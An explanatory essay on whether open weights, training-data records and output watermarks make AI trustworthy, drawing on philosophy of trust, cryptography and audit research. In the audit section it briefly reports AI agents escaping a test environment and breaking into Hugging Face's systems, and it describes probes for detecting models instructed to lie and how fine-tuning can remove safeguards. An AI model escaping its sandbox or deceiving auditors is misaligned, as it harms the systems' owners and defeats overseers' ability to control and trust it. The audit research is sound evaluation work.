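# Do inspectable weights, training-data records and output watermarks make AI systems trustworthy?

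## The claim and the terms it uses

Research institutes, software companies and legislators offer three kinds of openness as grounds for trusting an AI system. Developers can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They can record which data trained the model and where those data came from. They can also watermark its output with a statistical pattern that a detector can find but a reader cannot see.

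Suppose a regional government has to translate confidential documents between its official languages. A supplier offers it a language model, a program that reads and writes text. The government may download the weights and run the model on its own computers. The supplier also provides a list of training sources, and every translation will carry a watermark. Officials have to decide whether to rely on the model for tax notices and court letters, where a wrong word can cause someone to lose money or the chance of a hearing.

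Organisations already make decisions much like this one. According to *Apertus 1.5*, an announcement from the university EPFL, the Swiss canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with an in-house service that runs on Apertus. The model comes from a group of Swiss public institutions that includes EPFL. Nextcloud, whose collaboration software Germany's federal government uses, supplies its customers with Olmo 3, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Olmo 3 holds Nextcloud's top ethical rating. According to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*, that rating requires open-source software for training and running the model, a model that users can host on their own machines, and public training data. Besides openness, Nextcloud wanted a model small enough to run well on consumer hardware.

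### Inside a language model

To run a language model, software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. The model calculates with numbers, so the software replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

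Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds the products. If its weights are 0.5 and −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5, and the inputs 4 and 1 give 1. (Most designs then apply another simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero.) These results are activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a particular input. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. The "7B" in Olmo 3 7B, the version Nextcloud chose, stands for roughly seven billion weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and read every activation. A customer who uses a model through a company's website normally sees only the text it produces.

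Training sets the weights automatically. The developer has the model predict the next token in existing text, compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. For example, suppose the same small unit should have produced 1 for the inputs 3 and 1, but produced 0.5. The squared error is 0.25. The training software works out how steeply that error changes with each weight (−3 for the first, −1 for the second) and moves each weight in the opposite direction by a small fraction of that amount, here one hundredth. The weights become 0.53 and −0.99, and the same inputs now give 0.6. For a large language model, the developer repeats this over text that can run to trillions of tokens, according to a 2024 report on models with public weights by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency.

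Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that starts from finished weights and uses a smaller, chosen set of examples. The regional government could fine-tune its model on an archive of approved translations to teach it the office's legal vocabulary. Because fine-tuning alters the weights, the result may behave differently from the model the developer published. A model is only one part of a working system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters that block some inputs and outputs.

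### Open-weight, open-source and fully open

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. According to NTIA, users can adapt such a model to purposes its developer never planned, including harmful ones. They can also run it without sending any data to the developer, which appeals to offices with confidential files. NTIA adds that the developer cannot take the model back once it is released. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to prevent any single party from controlling it.

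The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares an open-weight release to a cake without the recipe. The recipient can add icing but cannot change the ingredients. A developer who suspects a model would be safer without Reddit posts in its training data cannot remove them and retrain it, and a regulator cannot measure bias in the data without access to it.

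The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than published weights for a model to count as open source. Under its Open Source AI Definition (version 1.0, 2024), anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", OSI's term for a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them.

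The definition does not always require developers to release their training data. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, explains the exception using medical AI. Privacy law may forbid a developer from sharing patient records, but a full description of them would let another hospital build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The developer must still release any data it can legally reshare, and must state where to get data that others can inspect or buy elsewhere.

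When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Ai2's OLMo and Google's T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, which have downloadable weights, failed. Most prominent releases still include only the weights or little more. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that OSI asks for. The definition may change, as OSI has begun a series of meetings on its future. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) covers the first.

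A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. OSI treats checkpoints as welcome but optional. Apertus and Olmo 3 are fully open, as are the five small models in *Introducing Olmicro*, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026.

EU law sets a different standard for transparency. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*, a model with a free and open-source licence counts as highly transparent if the developer publishes its weights, its architecture (the plan of its layers) and information on its use. That list does not include training data. Under the Act's *Recital 104*, the developer must still publish a summary of the training content, because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about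 the data.

A model's training-data provenance is the record of which data trained it, where the data came from, under what terms, and how the developer processed them. A developer can publish this record while keeping the weights secret, or release the weights and withhold the record.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

An output watermark is a hidden pattern in the content a model produces. In text, the software that picks each next token can slightly favour tokens selected by a secret rule. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone who knows the rule can count those tokens and find more of them than chance would explain.

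Signed metadata, unlike a watermark, is a note attached to a file. It records how someone made and edited the file, and carries a digital signature that exposes later changes to the note. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The leading example is Content Credentials, a format from an industry coalition called C2PA. If an official copies a paragraph from a translated document into an email, the email keeps the watermark's statistical pattern but not the credentials, which remain attached to the original file.

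### Transparency, trust, trustworthiness and accountability

Transparency means making information about a system available to the people it concerns. The EU AI Act's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* uses the word broadly, to cover traceability and explainability as well as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and telling the organisations that deploy it what it can and cannot do. PANELFIT, an EU research project that published guidance on these principles, ties traceability to documenting datasets and processes, so that someone can later find out why a system made a wrong decision. The supplier's list of training sources serves traceability, while a line at the foot of a letter saying that a machine translated it serves the recipient's right to know.

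Trust is an attitude. The officials trust the model if they rely on its translations without checking each one. A system is trustworthy if it is reliable, competent and honest enough for the task to deserve that trust, whether or not anyone gives it. An office that never compares its letters with the originals may trust a model that writes fluently but garbles deadlines. Another office may reject a model that gets every deadline right, because a newspaper ran a story about a different one. Transparency is different from both trust and trustworthiness, since the supplier could publish every file behind the model that garbles deadlines and it would still garble them.

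Accountability is an arrangement in which someone must answer for a system and other people can make them correct it or face consequences. A contract that obliges the supplier to fix errors within a week and pay for any harm creates accountability, even if the supplier keeps its weights secret. An office that downloads a fully open model under a licence with no warranty can examine everything but may have nobody to hold to account. Recital 27 lists accountability and transparency as two of seven separate principles.

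### The claim as an argument

The claim that openness makes an AI system trustworthy compresses an argument with three premises:

1. Accuracy: the disclosure is true of the system in use.
2. Relevance: it bears on the question at hand.
3. Use: someone can check it and act on what they find.

If all three hold, the argument runs, the disclosure gives people a reason to trust the system for their task.

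For the translation office, the disclosure would be inaccurate if the supplier published one set of weights but ran a later, fine-tuned set on the service that the officials use. Relevance depends on what the officials want to know. A list of sources may show whether the developer trained on private correspondence, but the officials are worried about whether court letters are translated correctly. Use requires someone with the skill, equipment and time to examine what the supplier has disclosed, and enough authority to refuse the contract or get a fault repaired. An outside laboratory could do the examining, provided its findings reach someone who can act on them.

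The kinds of openness also address different questions.

| Disclosure | Question it could answer | What the translation office might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What will the model do? | Errors on its own past documents, and signs in the activations of how they arise |
| Training-data record | What went into the model? | Legal texts in each official language, and material that the developer had no right to use |
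| Watermark or signed metadata | Where did this output come from? | Whether a disputed letter came from the model or from a human translator |

### Who makes the claim

Ai2 makes this claim for full openness. In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), under the heading "Trust requires open evidence", the institute argues that researchers need a model's data, code, checkpoints, evaluations and training process to reproduce results and test claims about safety. It says trust comes from letting independent researchers examine this evidence instead of relying only on a developer's assurances. This makes outside scrutiny the source of trust, which goes further than the heading's claim that open evidence is a condition of it. Ai2 supports the argument with studies by outside researchers on its Olmo models.

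Others who build or use fully open models state the claim more briefly. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, describes its aim as "trustworthy, transparent AI" that organisations can build on with confidence. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor at the Basel news outlet Bajour, which runs Apertus in its newsroom, told EPFL, "we know what we're building on." Marcel Klehr, a software engineer at Nextcloud, put it more cautiously to Ai2, saying that fully open models "create the possibility" of an AI that people can audit and control.

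The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) version of the claim is largely a warning about relying on weights alone. In OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James considers a user who wants to know why a model gave a certain output, or whether to trust it. Steen-James writes that the weights offer some insight, but the user cannot fully answer either question without the code and the training data, or at least information about the data. OSI's page about open weights calls them "only a fraction of the information required for full accountability". OSI accepts them for some low-stakes uses but finds them insufficient for healthcare, autonomous vehicles and financial underwriting. On the same page, it predicts that complete transparency will make models more acceptable to a wary public, which is a claim about trust rather than trustworthiness. OSI also says that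 its definition neither guides nor enforces trustworthy development, and that safety is a separate discussion.

The EU has official wording for the claim. The AI Act's stated aims include the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, a phrase that the European Parliament and Council (2026) repeated when they amended the Act. The legislators associate seven principles with that aim, including transparency. The Act also requires providers to mark AI output. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the drafters of the voluntary code on marking named promoting trustworthy AI among its objectives. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), "Transparency is how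 we protect trust." Virkkunen was speaking of people's trust in what they see, hear and read, whereas Ai2 and OSI are concerned with trust in the model.

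## When openness is a reason to trust

Virkkunen spoke of trust as something to protect, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that simply aiming for more trust is foolish, because people can trust the wrong things. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing note written with the banker James Bardrick, she gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who conned hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. More trust would not have helped his victims, who needed to see that they should mistrust him.

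### Disclosure and its audience

O'Neill's argument about transparency has three premises:

1. To place trust well, people must judge whether a person or institution is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand.
2. Transparency only puts material in the public domain.
3. People can judge from that material only if they can get at it, understand it and assess it, and those with little time or knowledge often can't.

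It follows that transparency alone does not enable people to place trust well.

O'Neill grants that publicity gives institutions some incentive to meet expected standards, but it can also make them evasive. *Transparency is Surveillance* (Nguyen, 2022) quotes O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, which warn that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth", and that employers may write references that reveal nothing. This worry applies more to documents than to weights, because a supplier can describe its training sources vaguely but cannot make the weights vague without breaking the model.

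Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question what people gain by looking inside a system at all. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Their central argument is roughly this:

1. Calls for transparency often assume that whoever can see inside a system can know how it works, and can therefore govern it.
2. People can see a system without knowing how it works, and can know how it works without having any power over it.

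Being able to inspect a model is therefore not enough to make anyone accountable for it. An official at the translation office who read one weight per second would need about 220 years to read a seven-billion-weight model, and would still not know why it garbles deadlines. An outside laboratory might find the reason but have no way to make the supplier retrain the model.

*Transparent to whom?* (2018) adds that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a "critical audience". That audience can be small. The people who receive tax notices don't have to understand language models, as long as someone competent examines the model and the office has good reason to believe that person's report.

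### Trust from a track record

People also rely on many things that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the corresponding position on medical AI the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using a system's output without an explanation once the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes the reasoning as a consistency argument that AI should face the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

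Insisting on explanations has a drawback too, since a plausible explanation can be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations, on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a general version of this view for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. A computation is opaque to people who cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result, and most scientific computing is opaque to everyone. Durán and Formanek argue that people can still be justified in believing the result. Their premises are that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs, and that evidence from outside a computation can show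 it to be reliable. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

Durán and Formanek count four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first, verification and validation, means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second, robustness analysis, means checking whether differently built models agree. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One modelled individual people, and the other modelled populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although one put the share of people infected 5 to 10% higher. The other two sources are the past successes and failures of the techniques involved,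 and expert judgement, which is usually weak evidence by itself. Researchers must also have reasons to rely on each source. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán later extended the account to machine learning, including deep neural networks.

The translation office could build its own record. Suppose bilingual lawyers check 1,000 letters picked at random and find no serious errors. If the model made serious errors in 0.3% of letters, a sample of that size would contain none only about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). The office can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, without inspecting the model's weights.

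### The limits of a track record

The lawyers' result covers only letters like the ones they checked. A new tax law or an update to the model could introduce errors that the sample could not have contained. Durán and Formanek accept this restriction. They infer reliability only from one situation to similar ones, and warn that a method that has worked well in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one.

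Probably the best argument for inspecting a model is that using it can change the conditions that made its past predictions accurate. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict which pneumonia patients will die, and found that the models rated patients with asthma as safer than average. This matched the hospital records because doctors had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that had kept those patients alive. Testing on more of the same records would have confirmed the prediction. The researchers gave up some accuracy for a model they could read, in which they could correct the number attached to asthma.

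The record also depends on who is using the system. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses a rescue robot whose screen may label an object "door, 100%". A novice may take that as certain, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more careful, so the same output can lead to an unreliable belief in one person and a reliable one in another. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate rises with the stakes. On that view, a record good enough for internal memos may not be good enough for court letters.

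Most users cannot make these judgements alone, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to make them. Certifiers would need a "construction model", which describes the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. Even trust based on a track record therefore requires some disclosure, though developers can make it to a few competent people instead of the public.

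Holm has a different objection, about decisions that a doctor and patient make together. Suppose an AI system ranks the options for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. She cannot learn from its accuracy in past cases why this option is better for her than the others, and Holm argues that she needs to know why to make an informed choice. Critics doubt that current methods can supply the reason, because explanations generated after the fact may be plausible but have little to do with how the system reached its answer. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate.

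### Published cryptography

The strongest evidence for openness comes from computer security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it. Modern cryptographers follow this rule by publishing the method and keeping only the key secret. As Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, the US standards agency NIST applies the rule by choosing cryptographic standards through competitions with several rounds. Every candidate must have a fully public description, and the whole research community can try to break it.

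Researchers found an attack on SIDH, a method for agreeing on secret keys, that also worked against SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Hall and colleagues use the case to show why researchers should state their assumptions clearly, so that when one is broken, others can quickly drop any idea that relies on it. Publication had led to what O'Neill calls well-placed mistrust.

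Openness helps in cryptography partly because cryptographers can understand the designs they attack. A cipher's specification lists a limited number of operations, and its designers can explain what each is for. Nobody can do that for most of a model's weights. Hall and colleagues add that a security system's design is usually separate from the private data it handles, whereas a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data used to train it.

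A cipher also has a stated goal. Security engineers write a threat model that sets out which attacks a system should resist, under what conditions, and which threats it does not cover. A cipher's designers might promise that someone who has the encrypted message and the full method, but not the key, cannot work out the contents, and one successful attack would disprove that claim. The claim that a system translates court letters correctly is much harder to test, because good translators disagree about wording and no one can list every way a letter might go wrong. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have done more to define their systems' guarantees than to specify which failures those guarantees leave out.

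Finally, many people try to break cryptographic systems. Researchers publish successful attacks as academic papers, and companies pay rewards for reports of flaws. Open-weight models can attract attackers as well, and publishing the weights clearly helps this work because anyone can experiment on a downloaded copy, while the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage such experiments. But the security expert Bruce Schneier has cautioned that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Open-weight developers cannot recall old copies, and may not know how to correct a model without causing new errors. For this reason, some people think biosecurity, where weaknesses are also hard to fix, is a better comparison for AI than cryptography.

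### Experiments with a transparent model

Even a model simple enough to read may not help the person using it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people and hypotheses recorded in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds the results. Both groups saw the same predicted prices, but only one saw the fixed numbers, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

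The researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model did not account for how unusual this is, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction. In three of the experiments, people who could see the model's price per bathroom corrected the prediction less than people who could not, although seeing it might be expected to help them spot the problem sooner.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Correction by people who saw the numbers |
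|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller without the warning, no significant difference with it |

In the first experiment, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about three times in a thousand if showing the numbers made no difference. As expected, people who saw the numbers of a simple version of the model, which used only bathrooms and floor area, were better at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though participants would on average have done better to accept the predictions than to adjust them.

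Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information distracted people from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the gap, which supports this explanation. The third experiment is also consistent with it, because people who had already priced the apartments themselves had had a chance to notice the layout. A translation office could use both remedies by flagging letters unlike those it has tested and by having officials read the original before the translation.

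The participants were members of the public working on a single task, and specialists might do better. The researchers themselves did better, since they designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing the $350,000 in the model and realising it would make such an apartment look far too expensive.

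## What outsiders can check when they hold the weights

Someone who holds a model's weights can run checks that are impossible through a website or an API, which lets other software send inputs to a company's model and get outputs back. Nobody, however, can read billions of weights the way Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the price per bathroom in their apartment model.

### What the weights permit

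The simplest check is whether two parties have the same model. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight produces a different string. If the translation office and an outside laboratory get the same string from their copies, the laboratory's findings apply to the office's copy. The office can recompute the string every month to check that nobody has swapped the file.

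Holding the weights also lets outsiders repeat a test exactly. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same tax notice may come out differently on two runs. Someone who runs the model can fix the random choices and every other setting, although different hardware may still round numbers differently, which occasionally changes a token. They can also keep the same weights for years, while an API customer depends on the company to keep the old version running.

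Besides reading activations, someone who holds the weights can compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a number in the model or its input changed slightly. An auditor can use gradients to look for failures. For example, instead of trying thousands of phrases, the auditor can calculate which changes to a letter's wording would make the model most likely to leave out a deadline.

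Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary questions don't. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a computer may still have the knowledge, and a little extra training on examples of compliance may get it to answer. Testers have good reason to try this on an open-weight model because NTIA points out that malicious users can fine-tune the safeguards away and distribute the altered model. Some companies allow fine-tuning through an API, but they set the conditions.

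Finally, outsiders can test a downloaded model without the developer's consent or knowledge. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an investigation that did depend on the developer, after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

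### What testers have found

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used downloaded weights to measure how much of particular books a model can reproduce. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, then multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the book's next 50 tokens to get the probability that it would reproduce them all exactly. For that to be 50%, the individual probabilities must average about 98.6%, since 0.986^50 ≈ 0.5. Someone who sees only generated text would have to request the continuation repeatedly and count the matches, which could take thousands of requests for a passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reproduced.

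Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing 50-token passages that together covered 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. The results vary too much between models and books to support a general claim that language models do, or don't, store the books they train on. The method works only for text the tester already has, so the translation office could use it to check for its own confidential letters but not for strangers' letters.

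Governments test open-weight models too. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has assessed several from China. The latest assessment on NIST's list, published on 17 September 2026, covers GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

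CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the previous version, describes how the centre tests a model. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers, without using Z.ai's API. They checked their set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two standard tests. Then they ran tests for which Z.ai had not reported scores, including some that CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on them.

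GLM-5.2 did less well on the private tests. Z.ai had placed it roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, against 87% for Opus 4.8. On a private one, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 42% against 61%, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Keeping the test private makes this result more convincing, but it also prevents others who have the weights from repeating it.

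CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about computer attacks, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, a difference that would matter to a translation office.

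All of these CAISI results come from black-box testing, which examines a model only through its inputs and outputs. Having the weights let CAISI control the tests and work independently of Z.ai, but CAISI did not use them to examine the model's internals. CAISI measured the American models' capabilities using versions that the public cannot get, with some safeguards switched off. Testers can also begin before a model's weights are public. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

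### Looking for bias inside a model

White-box inspection examines a model through its weights or activations. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses it to look for bias in four simulated decisions, including whether a loan applicant is a good or bad credit risk. The usual black-box test changes "male" to "female" in each applicant's profile and compares the predictions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the swap changed the predicted chance of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points on average.

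Cyberey and colleagues changed how the model represented gender internally instead:

1. They gave the model sentences with varying degrees of gendered language and recorded its activations.
2. From these they calculated a steering vector, the direction in which the activations shift as text becomes more feminine.
3. They removed gender from the loan profiles. As the model processed each profile, they cancelled any lean its activations still had along that direction and then added a chosen amount of the vector.
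4. They measured how the predicted chance of bad credit changed with the amount added.

Step 3 replaces the activations h with h − ρv̂ + λv, where v is the steering vector, v̂ is v scaled to length one, and ρ is the component of h along v̂. The auditor varies λ from −1 (masculine) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (feminine). The bias score is the slope of the line relating the prediction to λ.

Llama's score was −5.1, so moving from neutral to fully feminine lowered the predicted chance of bad credit by about five percentage points. The model was treating men as worse credit risks, which the ordinary test had barely detected.

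Changing a model's activations might create an effect that no real applicant would meet. To check for this, Cyberey and colleagues ran another black-box test, using first names in the profiles instead of the words "male" and "female". With names that belong almost entirely to one sex, the gap was 4.3 points. The bias was real, but a tester without the weights could have found it by choosing better inputs. For another model, Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was nearly the same in the original black-box test and the steering test (1.3 and 1.2 points).

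Simulated trials by Cyberey and colleagues give more reason for caution about the exact scores. A model had to convict or acquit a defendant based on a short statement written in either African American Language or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, conviction rates differed by 2.9 points between the dialects, while steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers gave a score of 19.7. The score fell to 4.6 when the steering vector was derived from a different collection of texts. Both vectors pointed to more convictions for Black defendants, but an auditor could not confidently say how many more. Black-box testing did worse. When the prompt stated the defendant's race outright, the gap reversed, and the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often.

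### How much the access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the original case for white-box audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An auditor who can only query a model finds only the failures that the chosen inputs happen to trigger.
2. An auditor with the weights, activations and gradients can search for failures more widely, study what causes them and fine-tune the model.
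3. Rigorous audits therefore need more than black-box access.

They also wanted auditors to see documents, code and data from the model's development. The loan audit supports the first premise, because a test that changed one word missed a bias that a test using names exposed. But the argument doesn't show how much each kind of access improves an audit, or whether auditors could do as well by running more queries.

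Goyal and colleagues measured this in three experiments by training a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it could use and how far into the audited model it had access. Access here means the model's output probabilities and activations. They did not test what an auditor gains from fine-tuning.

In a fairness experiment, the researchers trained 1,650 small models and tested how well a probe could estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large probes. Showing the probe the model's activations cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mostly needs more of them.

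Access mattered much more for catching a dishonest developer. In this test, the developer of a small model answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to make the false answer look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how likely it was to rate a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. Adding the number behind each answer raised the score by 0.08 on average, and adding the activations raised it by roughly another 0.11. Faking a full set of activations that fits the question is harder than changing a yes to a no.

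The last experiment tested whether the probe could detect lies by four open-weight language models instructed to deceive. With 3,000 examples of text and output probabilities but no activations, it scored 0.90. With activations from a single layer, it scored 0.92 after only 100 examples and 0.98 after 3,000. Using activations from more layers barely improved the score.

The probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user announces a harmful purpose. For some kinds of lie, more access made the probe worse, probably because it had fitted too closely to the kind it trained on. A better-designed probe might do more with the same access, so these scores are a minimum for what that access allows. Still, they suggest that an auditor with full access to a model can miss a deception that differs from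 the examples used to build the probe.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can do with queries alone. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 flawed copies. In some copies, a factor that raises a patient's risk lowered the predicted risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using a tool that returned only predictions.

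The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%) and listed it first in all but one of those 69. All three misses involved the same audited model, whose flaw was the smallest of its kind. Liu and Yang found that also supplying the weights made little difference for two unaltered neural networks. The simplified formulas that GPT-6 Astra wrote to describe these networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it did not.

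The audits also produced many doubtful warnings. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but very small features of the models, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find. A hospital would have to sort through such reports even for models with no planted flaw.

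This was also easier than auditing a language model. The prompt listed the three kinds of problem to find, and each model took only 25 facts about a patient, which an auditor can vary one at a time. A language model accepts any text, and its worst behaviour may appear only after a phrase no tester thinks to try.

The translation office will therefore probably learn more about the ordinary error rate by spending money on checking more letters than on reading activations. Access to the weights is more useful if the office suspects the supplier of faking its answers, or if the dangerous inputs are hard to guess.

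### When the service differs from the published model

An outside laboratory may test the published weights thoroughly, but the public may use the model through a service that can change its behavior. A service usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's text. It may also add web access and filters, as ChatGPT does. With the same weights, a chatbot told to keep its answers short may leave out a warning that the laboratory saw every time.

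Even small settings can affect how well a model performs. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. The Hugging Face page for the next version, GLM-5.3, lists three levels of reasoning effort, with a note to keep the highest when reproducing the published scores. A company hosting the model could choose the lowest to save money.

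Hosts can also save money by compressing the weights. At 16 bits per weight, a seven-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes, and rounding each weight to 8 bits halves that. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to be serving it. The centre confirmed that two benchmark scores held up, though rare answers could still have changed. It also warns that hosted versions may give different results from its own, especially on security and safeguards.

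A host could even run a cheaper model under the same name. Customers can't catch this with a hash, because they never receive the file. They may not know which model they are using. As NTIA notes, a company can customise an open model and sell the result as a closed product. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track.

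*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way for outsiders to check whether a hosted service is running a model's published weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a private copy of the weights, collecting about ten answers per prompt from each. A statistical test then checks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the service is probably not running the model as released. The test's median detection rate was 77% across a range of deliberate alterations.

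Of 31 commercial services tested in the summer of 2024, which offered four of Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be compression, fine-tuning or a different model, and a service that differs may still work well. Some of the other 20 may also differ, given how many alterations the test missed.

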